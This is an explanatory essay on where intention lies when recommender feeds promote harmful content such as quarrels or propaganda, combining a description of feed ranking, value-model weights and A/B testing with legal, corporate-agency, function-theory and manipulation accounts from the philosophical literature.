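# Where Intention Lies in Recommender Systems: Designers, Objectives or the System Itself

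## How a feed is ranked, and what it means to intend a result

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. Social networks use them to fill their feeds, and streaming services, news sites and online shops use them too. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually needs no query, so the user opens the app and finds the items already in order. Around 2010, Facebook's engineers still set that order with a short formula that included their own guesses about which kinds of post people liked best. Today's large feeds derive most of their behaviour from records of what people clicked, watched, shared and skipped.

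A feed of this kind may fill with quarrels even though its code contains no rule about quarrels and no employee decided that users should see more of them. But people at the company did choose the quantity that the system increases. Whether anyone intended the quarrels depends partly on how the feed is put together and partly on what "intend" means, which lawyers and philosophers understand somewhat differently.

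### From a pool of posts to a feed

Large recommenders rank items in similar stages. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe these stages in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, with help from practitioners at Meta, Google and Spotify. In the first stage, moderation, staff and automated filters remove items that break the platform's policies. A fast, rough step then cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower step scores each candidate and sorts them by score. Many systems finally compare the top items with one another, so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

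X, formerly Twitter, published new code for its feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the notes to a May update, X (2026) lists two main sources of candidate posts: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from strangers that a learned model retrieves based on the user's past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. People choose the sources, the filters and the age limit, while the strangers' posts retrieved for a given user depend on data.

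The next stage, prediction, relies mostly on data. For each candidate post, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. X's list has 15, from liking, replying and reposting to muting the author and reporting the post. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), explains that the method basically looks at what similar users did with similar posts in the past. Engineers train the model to make these predictions accurately. They do not program in that photos do better than text, or that a certain user keeps engaging with posts about football. X's own description of its system lists hand-written filters, a set of weights and a step that lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so its claim to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" may be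 fair for the model's inputs but not for the whole system.

A model trained this way can pick up categories that nobody asked for. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match film thumbnails to their race, for instance by showing Black users an image of two minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan says both can be true, because viewing habits correlate with race closely enough for an algorithm to reconstruct something like it.

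People define what the model learns to predict. *From Features to Transformers* (2025), a paper on LinkedIn's feed, describes a model that predicts likes, comments, shares, clicks and long views, along with an overall "contribution", which means the member liked, commented or shared. Somebody at LinkedIn chose that definition, which counts a like and a comment equally.

The predictions still have to become one number. The usual tool is a value model, a formula that adds up the predicted actions, each times a weight:

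score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

X gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Instagram's value model as "a formula, not a learned function". Meta's engineers can add a term to it within hours and remove it just as quickly.

On some platforms, engineers more or less set the weights by hand. At Instagram, staff instead pick a few "north-star" metrics, and an automated search tests weights on live users to find ones that raise those metrics. A metric here is a measured quantity, such as watch time or comments, that a company uses as a target or to judge a change. An objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to maximize. A feed can have more than one objective. Engineers train the prediction model for accuracy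 and tune the value model to raise the metrics.

Companies settle on measures of engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time, because they can observe how a user reacts, or doesn't, to every post. A platform may care about revenue, returning users and perhaps civic life, but an engineer can't use any of these to judge whether a particular post in one person's feed was a good pick. Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of behaviours in the ordinary use of a platform that people take to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement is a proxy for that value, and according to Narayanan, the developers know its limits.

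Before a change reaches everyone, the company runs an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the changed system and the rest keep the old one. Teams set guardrails, which are limits on how far a change may lower other metrics, and negotiate when a change improves one metric but worsens another. Chen and colleagues report that a new term in Instagram's value model raised by 0.63% a measure of users' interest in posts from accounts they do not follow, but cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%. Meta launched it. Another term left the number of visits flat, and Meta launched it because it moved photos and shorter posts up the feed. So the people who approve a launch have often seen its measured side effects.

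### Two posts and one weight

A small change can reorder a feed, as this invented example shows. Suppose a feed has two candidate posts for one user, and its value model counts only likes and comments. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, with a predicted 0.20 chance of a like and 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B is a quarrel about a local election, with a predicted 0.05 chance of a like and 0.06 chance of a comment. The weight on likes stays at 1, and the company adjusts the weight on comments.

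| Weight on comments | Score of A | Score of B | Top of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.11 | A |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | tie |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.95 | B |

The order flips at a comment weight of 3. Nobody wrote a rule that favours quarrels, and the formula takes only a pair of probabilities as input, not whether B is a quarrel.

The probabilities are unrealistically high, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they get, but the weights are plausible. Facebook once weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post and so a weak source, reports that X's published code gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. A ratio of ten would put B ahead by 0.65 to 0.30. The same post relays an innocent reason for large weights. Replies are much rarer than likes, so a reply needs a larger weight for its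 small probability to affect the order. The weights also multiply a prediction about one viewer, not a count of past reactions, so B could rise before anyone had commented on it.

Who intended B's rise? B's author may have written it to start a fight. Thousands of users who joined earlier quarrels supplied the data from which the model learned that this user might join another. One engineer trained the model, another proposed the weight of 15 (or picked a metric and let the search find 15), and a manager read the test results and approved the launch. Quite possibly, none of these employees ever thought about quarrels.

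The look of a result is poor evidence of what anyone intended. Narayanan thinks online advertisements that feature earwax or toenail fungus almost certainly come from software that maximises clicks, though they can easily pass for the work of someone who enjoys disgusting people. So few people click on any advertisement that a picture counts as a success if 0.1% of viewers click out of morbid curiosity, and the many it repels don't lower its score. But he notes that advertisers have learned to exploit this, so some of the people involved do know what they are doing.

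### The legal ladder of intention

Criminal lawyers have the most developed vocabulary for such cases, because the same death can be murder or manslaughter depending on the killer's state of mind. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, ranks the common law's categories by how much blame they carry, drawing mainly on the law of England and Wales with comparisons to the United States. An act that meets the standard for one category also meets the standards for those below it. The names of the categories vary between countries, and English judges have avoided defining intention for juries.

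Direct intention, the highest level, means acting in order to bring a result about, either as an end or as a means to an end. The Model Penal Code, an American template that many states have adapted, defines it in terms of the person's "conscious object". A result sought only as a means is still fully intended. In a 1960 case, an English court held that a man who had bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever he hoped to achieve by it. The odds of success do not matter either. An assassin who hits her target after firing from so far away that she would very probably miss directly intended to hit it.

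A person has oblique intention when they do not aim at a result but know that their action is virtually certain to cause it. Ashton takes the standard example from the Law Commission of England and Wales. A man places a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Following the case of *Woollin*, English judges tell jurors that they may infer intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this.

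That wording leaves a gap, since the bomb might well be a dud. The Law Commission proposed to close it by asking what the man knew would happen if his plan succeeded. A further proviso protects a father who throws his child out of a burning house. He knows the fall will seriously injure the child, but he acts to save the child's life, and it would be perverse to convict him of intending the harm.

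Philosophers often define intention more narrowly. According to the doctrine of double effect, as Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) summarise it in *SHAPE*, it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a merely foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. On this usage a foreseen side effect is not intended, so the bomber does not intend the deaths. His act is still monstrous, since insurance fraud is not a good that could justify them. Some disputes over whether a company "intended" a side effect are therefore about the meaning of the word, and they end once both parties say whether they count oblique intention.

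Recklessness, the next level down, means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. The person must be aware of the risk, but an outside standard determines whether it was unreasonable. A person is negligent if she fails to take the care that a reasonable person would take, whether or not she saw the risk. Civil courts deal with most negligence, whereas criminal offences often require at least recklessness. Strict liability, the lowest level, requires only proof of the harm.

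Ashton points out that a tiny risk, repeated often enough, becomes a near certainty, which is a particular difficulty for automated systems. If a hypothetical change to a feed had a one in 100,000 chance of seriously harming each user, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one such harm among a million users would be above 99.99%. An engineer who knows this takes a small risk with each person but can be virtually certain that someone will be harmed. The definitions do not make clear whether that is recklessness, oblique intention or neither. Carmakers are in the same position with every model they sell, and few people would say that they intend the crashes.

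Teams that rank the two posts identically can still fall on different rungs of the ladder. One team sets the comment weight at 15 because quarrels bring people back to the app, so it directly intends the rise of posts like B, as a means. Another hopes for friendly conversation but knows from its tests that quarrels are virtually certain to rise, so it obliquely intends that result. A team that suspects quarrels will rise and launches without good reason is reckless, and a team that doesn't check when a careful team would have is negligent. An investigator would need the teams' emails and test reports more than their code to tell them apart. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

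### Desire, foresight, function and responsibility

People can intend a result they do not want. In the standard example, a patient books a painful tooth extraction she would much rather not have, because she wants to be free of toothache later. Similarly, a product manager might find heated comment threads unpleasant but set out to produce them to improve some other metric. People can also want a result without intending it, like an employee who would enjoy a more quarrelsome feed but does nothing to bring it about.

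Foresight is only knowledge, so a person can foresee a result without intending it. The bomber obliquely intends the deaths because he foresees them and goes ahead anyway. A statistician at a platform who predicts that quarrels will rise, but has no say in the launch, foresees the result just as clearly and does not intend it in any sense.

A thing can have a function without anyone intending it. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists or is the way it is. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, although no one planned it. Similarly, a term in a value model may survive because it raised the number of visits in a test. Raising visits is then its function, even if its author had something else in mind. A term's function can also differ from its present effect. Chen and colleagues describe a term that Meta launched because it raised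 visits by 0.066%. After eight weeks of changes to the surrounding weights, that gain was no longer detectable, but the term still increased the time people spent in the feed.

Finally, responsibility is about who must answer for a result. On the lower rungs of the ladder, a person can be liable without intending anything. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report that most machine ethicists and policymakers seem to place moral responsibility on the humans who design or deploy an algorithm, even where the algorithm makes the decision. Someone can accept that view and still deny that those humans intended the particular decision.

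### Two kinds of opacity

People often call ranking systems black boxes. This can mean that we don't know how the system computes its output (opacity of mechanism), or that we don't know what it does, to whom and with what effect (opacity of behaviour).

Either can occur without the other. In a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, the leading entrants used a technique that sorted films and viewers by hidden attributes. The algorithm did not name these attributes, so an engineer could measure how well it predicted ratings without being able to say what a given attribute stood for. The two-post example is the opposite case. Anyone can do its multiplication and addition by hand, but they can't tell from the result how many quarrels will rise in the ranking across millions of feeds, which users will see them, or how they will affect those users.

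A/B tests only partly reduce the second kind of ignorance. They work well for detecting effects that appear in individuals within days or weeks. In an unusually long test, Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. As Narayanan explains, companies can rarely wait that long. A/B tests also can't detect harm to a whole society, because a feed that damages an election damages it for the test and control groups alike.

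Publishing code mainly addresses the first kind. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records Elon Musk's March 2023 promise that open code would let anyone interested determine, "with reasonable accuracy", what users would probably see. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed out that the release that year lacked key parameters, the trained models' weights and the data. Outsiders could study the outline of the mechanism but had little information about how it behaved.

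Opacity also differs from secrecy, because a feed's behaviour can be opaque even to the company that runs it, whereas secrecy concerns what the person being influenced does not know. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish secrecy of intent from secrecy of means. A user may know that a company built its feed to maximise her time on the platform, for example, but not know which kinds of post achieve this.

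### The candidates

The most obvious candidates for holding an intention behind B's rise are the designers. They include the engineers who set weights, the managers who choose metrics and approve launches, and the company as a whole, whose policy may be one that no single employee would recognise as their own. Another candidate is the objective, since a system tuned to raise comments could be said to have that purpose, whatever its makers hoped for. A third is the system itself. Ashton assumes that intention does not require a human brain, and proposes conditions under which an algorithm could have an intention.

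Or perhaps nobody and nothing intended B's rise. Adding a road to a network can slow traffic, even though every driver is trying to get home sooner. Narayanan uses that example to explain how a platform can behave in ways that its parts do not. He attributes many of the effects that people blame on "the algorithm" or "the users" to the interaction between the two.

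## The view that the designers intend what the system does

When a higher weight on comments lifts post B, the quarrel, to the top of a feed, the simplest answer is that the people who built the feed intended it. On this view a ranking system is a tool, and people can intend a result even when a tool produces it later, without them. Someone who sets a mousetrap and goes to bed intends to catch a mouse, even though she doesn't know which mouse will come and will be asleep when the trap springs.

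The makers of a feed are much further from its results than she is from the mouse, but they leave better evidence of their purpose. The same posts and predictions could serve many purposes, depending on the formula that combines them. A team that picks a metric, keeps the changes that raise it and drops most of the others has shown which purpose it has. The view requires that the designers aimed at a kind of result and that what happened was a result of that kind, but not that anyone pictured a particular user's feed.

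### Getting listeners hooked

Some designers describe their aims openly. In *Captivating algorithms*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver (2018) reports on fieldwork between 2011 and 2016 with people who built music recommenders in the United States. One of them, whom he calls Mike, was chief scientist of a personalised radio company he calls Willow. A listener typed in an artist's name, and Willow played an endless stream of similar music, adjusted to the songs the listener skipped or rated highly. The company had no such data on new users, so it played them hits to bring them back. Mike stated this intention directly: "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked."

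Recommender builders had once talked differently. In the mid-1990s they saw their systems as a way to help people faced with large catalogues, and they came to judge them by how accurately they predicted users' ratings. The standard measure was root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. If a system predicts four stars and two stars for films the user rates three and four, the gaps are 1 and 2, and the RMSE is √2.5, or about 1.6 stars. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had cut this error by 10%, but it never used the winning algorithm.

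The algorithm was unwieldy, and Netflix had moved from posting DVDs to streaming, where it cared more about keeping subscribers watching. Researchers were also losing faith in the measure. People often rated the same item differently on different occasions, and studies found that beyond a certain point better predictions did not go with more satisfied users. At a conference in 2014, Seaver watched Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with an enormous "RMSE" crossed out. Companies had turned to what Seaver calls captivation metrics, such as the number of daily users and the length of their sessions. Mike boasted that Willow measured the "retentive impact" of every change.

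This history supports the designers' view because it shows that retention was a choice. Netflix replaced one target with another when its business changed. Designers also had established techniques to use. In *Hooked* (2014), Nir Eyal taught companies to build habit-forming products. Eyal and a co-founder of Instagram were both alumni of a Stanford laboratory that BJ Fogg founded in 1998 to study how computers could change people's beliefs and behaviour.

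But Mike's remark was about the hits, the part of Willow's service that relied least on machine learning. Somebody thought of the rule that newcomers should hear hits, so it is little evidence of who intends the patterns that a model finds in data. Mike also wanted more than to hook people. Seaver noticed a tension between developers, who often expressed a strong desire to help users, and business people, who wanted to capture them. Treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction eased the tension, and Mike could say without apparent irony that he was working in his listeners' interest and trying to get them addicted. A designer who sincerely believes that people stay because they are happy intends them to stay, but does not intend to keep them there against their interests, even if he does so.

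### The hunter and the trap

The people Seaver met talked so often of hooking and capturing users that he began to think of recommenders as animal traps. In 1900 Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian, had published a survey of indigenous American traps. He pointed out that a hunter must know each species' food, likes and weaknesses, and builds that knowledge into the trap. When a bear pulls the trigger, the trap works as though the hunter's thought were "locked up in its parts". In 1996 the anthropologist Alfred Gell also wrote about traps, including one that releases a poisoned arrow when a curious chimpanzee investigates a strange thread. Gell saw such a trap as a scenario that binds hunter and prey together, even when the hunter is far away.

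Traps are a good model of intention at a distance, because the hunter can be miles away and the capture is still his doing. Seaver is more cautious. On his reading of Mason, the capture also depends on what the animal does, so it is not simply the hunter's will carried out.

A learned recommender also differs from a trap in that its designers don't need to have the knowledge it uses. A hunter must find out what bears like before he can build a trap. Nobody at a social network needs to know that a certain user can't resist quarrels, because the model learns this after the engineers have set it running. If a feed embodies a thought, it may be one that none of its designers had.

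Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are not moral agents, because an action requires an agent with mental states, including an "intending to act" that comes from the agent's freedom, and computers have no such thing. But she distinguishes computers from sticks and stones, because designers made them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She says this gives them intentionality, the philosophical term for being directed at something, which is broader than having an intention. A search engine is directed at returning results for a query because its makers built it to do so, although they did not specify every output for every input. Users then use it for their own purposes. Johnson therefore wants moral evaluation to cover designer, artefact and user together.

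Johnson argues that learning doesn't change this. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one and learns better ways of breaking in as it goes. Over time, neither the designer nor the person who launched it can know precisely how it works. Johnson says this makes no difference, because the program learns in the way somebody programmed it to learn. Their ignorance means only that they are doing something risky.

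Her argument ties the system firmly to its makers, but it doesn't show that they intend what the system does. The worm program learns better ways to reach a result its maker wanted. With a feed, people often complain about the method the system learned. The company wanted comments, and the model learned to get them through quarrels. The quarrels serve the company's goal, but perhaps nobody chose them as the means.

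The gap is plainer in Johnson's other main example, in which a landmine kills a child many years after a battle. The purposes of the mine's designer and the soldiers who laid it explain why it was there and why it exploded, but Johnson grants that none of them intended to kill that child. She also describes the makers of learning programs as taking risks, which is closer to recklessness or negligence than to intention.

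### Engineers, executives and the company

"The designers" can mean anyone from an intern to the board. Mike started at Willow as an intern and its first engineer, and for a time he was the only person working on its algorithm. By the time Seaver met him, he ran "teams of teams", and the algorithm had become dozens of smaller ones. Each handled one signal, such as what a song sounds like or how often a user clicks, and a master algorithm combined their outputs. An engineer on one of those teams may intend only to estimate clicks more accurately.

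Some engineers had quite different purposes from their employers. Seaver told Gupta, in *The Tensions of Tech*, that many of the people he studied were conflicted, especially those who worked at large streaming services. They tended to respond by building features that helped less popular artists find an audience. One person called a recommender "human all the way down" because it relied on data from its users, which means that many people besides the designers share the credit.

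Executives are more likely to have intended the overall aim, since they can set targets and decide what to launch, but they probably know less about how the system reaches those targets. Seaver told Gupta that he had focused on engineers and research scientists, so his fieldwork is weaker evidence about executives.

The remaining candidate is the company itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an intentional agent as anything that has states representing how things are and states encoding its goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those representations. A company could plausibly meet these conditions through its reports, targets and decision-making procedures.

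List argues that our best social science can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, and that this gives us a provisional reason to think they really are agents. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" need not be shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend. Members may disagree bitterly about the firm's goals, as long as we still need to treat the whole as an agent to explain its behaviour. The pedestrians on a street don't count as an agent, because treating them as one doesn't help explain what they do.

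A group can also reach a decision that none of its members would have made. Suppose that three managers have a rule that they launch a change only if it will raise return visits, is safe for users and is cheap to run. This is how they judge one proposal:

| | Raises visits? | Safe? | Cheap? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
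| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The managers unanimously reject the launch if they vote on it directly, but approve it if they vote on the three questions and apply their rule. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. He argues that any group that professes purposes will run into it, and is bound to resolve it by making its reasoning consistent at the group level. The managers would then launch the change deliberately, as a committee, although each of them thinks it fails the test. Real launches may seldom work like this. When one executive listens to everyone and then decides, the company's intention will usually match hers.

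Philosophers still dispute whether groups have minds of any kind. Anthony Quinton held that ascribing a belief to a group is only an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that this may be right about Quinton's example, the industrial working class, but not about firms. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

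The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis (2020) would count a company's algorithms as part of its mind. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he starts from the "extended mind thesis", which holds that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists its thinking, so a person's mind could include her calculator. He applies this thesis to companies and argues that the law must sometimes treat them as if they "know" the information on their servers and "intend" the decisions of their automated systems.

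Diamantis wants this for a practical reason. The main legal doctrine for attributing mental states to companies, *respondeat superior*, works through their employees. As he explains in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), it does not help when an algorithm does what a guilty employee would have done. A bank's software might trade on inside information, or rival shops' pricing software might settle on the same inflated prices, and in most such cases no programmer will have planned it. He proposes that when a company uses an algorithm in an employee's role, the law should attribute to the company the same mental state as it would if employees had behaved that way.

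Suppose a platform employs editors to order posts by hand, pays them according to how many comments the posts attract, and sees them put quarrels at the top every day. Most people would say that this company promotes quarrels on purpose. Under Diamantis's proposal, a court could say the same of a company whose ranking system produced the same pattern. The court would be deciding to treat the two companies alike, not finding that they had the same thing in mind, because an editor can recognize a quarrel while a value model only multiplies and adds. Diamantis's "as if" seems to allow for this, and he wants to avoid what he calls science fictions, such as robot minds. The comparison is also limited, since no staff of editors could order millions of personal feeds, and it is not obvious what human conduct a court should use instead.

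### An engineer who did not see it coming

Unforeseen results are an obvious problem for the view that designers intend what the system does. Pepp and co-authors describe an example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). An imaginary engineer at Instagram builds a system to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The system measures interest by how long people watch and whether they click on the advertisements. After some training, it shows Americans of all political persuasions far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are repelled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, so it seems wrong to say that he or she was trying to manipulate the viewers. Pepp and co-authors don't think the company need have been trying to manipulate them either.

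The engineer wanted to direct people to videos that already interested them, and used watch time to measure that interest. Watch time counted horrified viewers as interested ones, so the insurrection videos scored well even though they weren't what the engineer was after. A defender of the designers' view might answer that the engineer intended the system to show whatever would keep people watching, just as the owner of a mousetrap intends to catch a mouse without foreseeing which one. That answer is wrong about the engineer's aim, because keeping people watching was only a measure of it.

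By contrast, if someone like Mike, who wanted people to keep listening, had built the video system to keep people watching, he would have achieved his aim, though spreading calls for insurrection would not have been part of it.

A better reply for the defender is that the example ends too early. It covers only the period when the system's behavior surprises its maker, but platforms run their feeds for years and keep adjusting them. Once someone with the authority to change the system has noticed the videos and left it alone, the company is knowingly keeping the result, and the dispute becomes whether foreseen side effects are intended.

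How soon this happens depends on what the staff look at. A team that checks only retention will see that people are watching more but may not find out what those people are watching. Pepp and co-authors, who regard the algorithm itself as the manipulator, end by asking companies rather than individual engineers to take precautions before releasing such systems.

### Finding the company's intention

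In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Joris Graff (2025) doubts that we can find the relevant intention even in ordinary cases. In his example, Alice has been spending her free evenings at home. She scrolls through photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her life, sees an advertisement for a concert ticket seller and buys two tickets. The company rewards its algorithm for time on the site and clicks on advertisements, and the algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on concert advertisements after seeing party photos. On standard accounts, this is manipulation only if somebody intended it.

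Graff first considers the company. Whether companies have intentions is controversial, and he notes that most philosophers who have analysed group intentions trace them back to individuals. We might ascribe to a company whatever intentions best explain its policies and public statements, but he considers these dubious evidence because companies control them so carefully. The aims that companies admit to are also too general. Nys and Engelen found a manipulative state of mind in Google's advice to customers to consider several ways of making money from an app in order to "maximize" their revenue. Graff objects that this advice doesn't show what kinds of influence Google had in mind.

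The difficulty of proof is not a strong reason to stop attributing intentions to companies, since juries already infer individual defendants' intentions from their conduct. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) criticises lawmakers and scholars for assuming that companies require a fundamentally different procedure from people. A platform's conduct includes the metrics that its engineers tune the feed to raise. These are better evidence than a press release, because the engineers have to act on them. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal metrics for corporate knowledge that a court could examine. They might establish what a company knew, but a company can know about a result without aiming at it.

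Graff's complaint about vague aims is harder to answer. A retention target, or a weight of 15 on comments, is far more specific than a wish for revenue, and it is good evidence that a company wanted return visits or comments. But it is not evidence that anyone wanted Alice to feel inadequate or neighbours to quarrel about an election. An investigator would have to look for that evidence in the company's internal emails.

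Following Van de Poel and Royakkers, Graff notes that a harm may be foreseeable for a group even though no single member could reasonably have foreseen it. People can't intend what they can't foresee, so every employee could plausibly deny having intended the harm.

List would reply that the company may be answerable when its members are not. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but the courts never held anyone responsible in proportion to the disaster. List argues that a group can itself be responsible if it can make and follow moral judgements, has reasonable access to the relevant information and controls its choices.

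This may be a good reason to blame the ferry company, but nobody thinks the company intended the ship to sink. The three managers come closer to an intention that no individual has, because as a committee they knew what they were launching. Suppose instead that analysts in one office know that quarrels are spreading, engineers in another know that the weight on comments has gone up, and nobody connects the two. The company then has enough information to work out that it is promoting quarrels, but no plan to promote them. Graff himself treats the wrong in such cases as a form of negligence.

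## The view that the purpose lies in the objective

Even if no employee wanted the quarrels in a feed and the company had no plan to promote them, it would be odd to call them an accident. They return every day and might fade if the company cut the weight on comments from 15 to 1. Some philosophers hold that a result can be purposeful even if nobody had it in mind, as long as whatever produces it exists because it produces that result. On this view, a feed's purpose lies in its objective, which determines what is kept during training and testing.

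### What a heart is for

Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have them, so thumping isn't their function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright generalized this idea, arguing that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why it is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate.

Wright's theory counts too many effects as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people explains why the leak persists, but it is not the leak's function. Similarly, a feed could contain a bug that survives because it also breaks the dashboard on which engineers would have noticed it.

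Later theories exclude the leak by requiring selection. In the version that Buller describes as standard, a trait has the function of producing an effect if evolution at some point favoured the trait over alternatives because it had produced that effect. The leak doesn't qualify because it never competed with anything. Buller finds the condition about alternatives explicit in Ruth Millikan's work. Millikan also separates her project from that of writers, such as Wright, who set out to analyse the concept of function. If she is right to do so, people's awkwardness about saying that software has purposes is a weak objection to her theory.

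Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that learning from feedback, like evolution, keeps things because of their effects. Training a neural network preserves the combinations of internal settings that have the right effects and changes the others.

A feed goes through at least two processes of this kind, and they favour different things. Training the prediction model preserves settings that make its predictions accurate. If some settings respond to signs that a quarrel is starting, they survive because they help to predict comments, whether or not comments do anyone any good. Their function is therefore to predict comments. An A/B test then compares a new value model with the old one, and the company keeps whichever does better on its metrics, which is almost literally selection over an alternative. If a heavy weight on comments won its test by producing more of them, its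 function is to produce comments, and people who complain about quarrels are mostly objecting to this weight.

New things are a problem for any theory that explains function by selection. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that a newly invented gadget may clearly have a function although it has no history of selection. A value model also has no such history on the day an engineer writes it, and its function then seems to come from the engineer.

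*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) extends this thought to all AI systems. It proposes that a system's "deployment function" is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A part's function is whatever it does to contribute to that, even if nobody knows the part exists. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so on this account the minerals' function was to form the plates. The paper uses this example to answer Hurshman's argument that engineers can't give functions to the parts of an opaque network if they have no beliefs about those parts.

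The historical and deployment accounts lead to different conclusions about the imaginary Instagram engineer, who wanted to show people videos that already interested them and ended up showing them calls for insurrection. On the historical account, a part of the model that picks out gripping propaganda is working properly, because training kept it for raising watch time. On the deployment account, it is malfunctioning, because it does not help with what the engineer built the system to do. *Doing without etiological functions* favors the deployment account because researchers who study the insides of models usually want to know how well the parts serve the tasks we now use them for. That preference is sensible for someone repairing a system, but someone asking why the propaganda appeared needs the history. Deployment functions would also locate the purpose in people's intentions, so anyone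 who wants to locate it in the objective has to rely on the historical account.

### Influence without an intention

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson apply this kind of explanation to manipulation in "Manipulative Machines" (2022). They explain in a post for Cardiff University that most philosophers who work on manipulation think a manipulator must both intend to get someone to do something and show too little concern for that person as an agent. Algorithms don't seem to have intentions, so if they can manipulate people, manipulation must be defined without intention.

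A definition of manipulation that leaves out intention covers far too much. Suppose we define manipulation as any influence on people's desires that bypasses their rational decision-making. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has influenced his desires in a way that bypassed his reason, but has obviously not manipulated him.

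Pepp and co-authors therefore add the condition that a feature or behaviour that tends to influence people in this way counts as manipulation only if that tendency partly explains why the feature or behaviour is present. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, because it would look the same if Daniel had never reacted to it. The Instagram algorithm does, since it shows the propaganda partly because the videos tend to keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen. If viewers stopped responding, further training would presumably lead the algorithm to rank the videos lower.

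The condition requires only a partial explanation, so the engineer who chose watch time and whoever made the videos can also be part of it.

It is less clear which tendency explains why propaganda is recommended. A lecture that a viewer is glad to have watched raises watch time just as propaganda does, and the training process records only the minutes. A critic could say that propaganda is recommended because it holds attention, and that bypassing people's judgement is merely how it does so. Pepp and co-authors can reply that the extra minutes came from the bypassing. This reply seems right for a video that would lose its place without those minutes. If the video would have ranked highly anyway, the bypassing explains little about why it was recommended, and the case may not count as manipulation on their definition.

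In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) treats purpose as a matter of function. On his account, a website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of locking users in, and this explains the design even if no individual or group intended it. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, appeared to confess to such an intention when he said its makers knew that they were building something to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Even here, Klenk considers the connection between the intention and the influence on any one user tenuous, and probably opaque.

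Klenk then defines influence as manipulative if it has a goal but the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. He calls this the indifference view and illustrates it with YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system optimises for a particular goal, and in an important sense nothing constrains how it pursues that goal. If YouTube offers a viewer an extremist video, the explanation does not depend on whether the video would show the viewer any reason to watch it.

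In *(Online) Manipulation*, he had called the missing element care, but he later dropped the word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy. He also argues in that paper that manipulation need not be hidden. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. By the same reasoning, a feed that maximises viewing time could be manipulative even if the company disclosed that objective.

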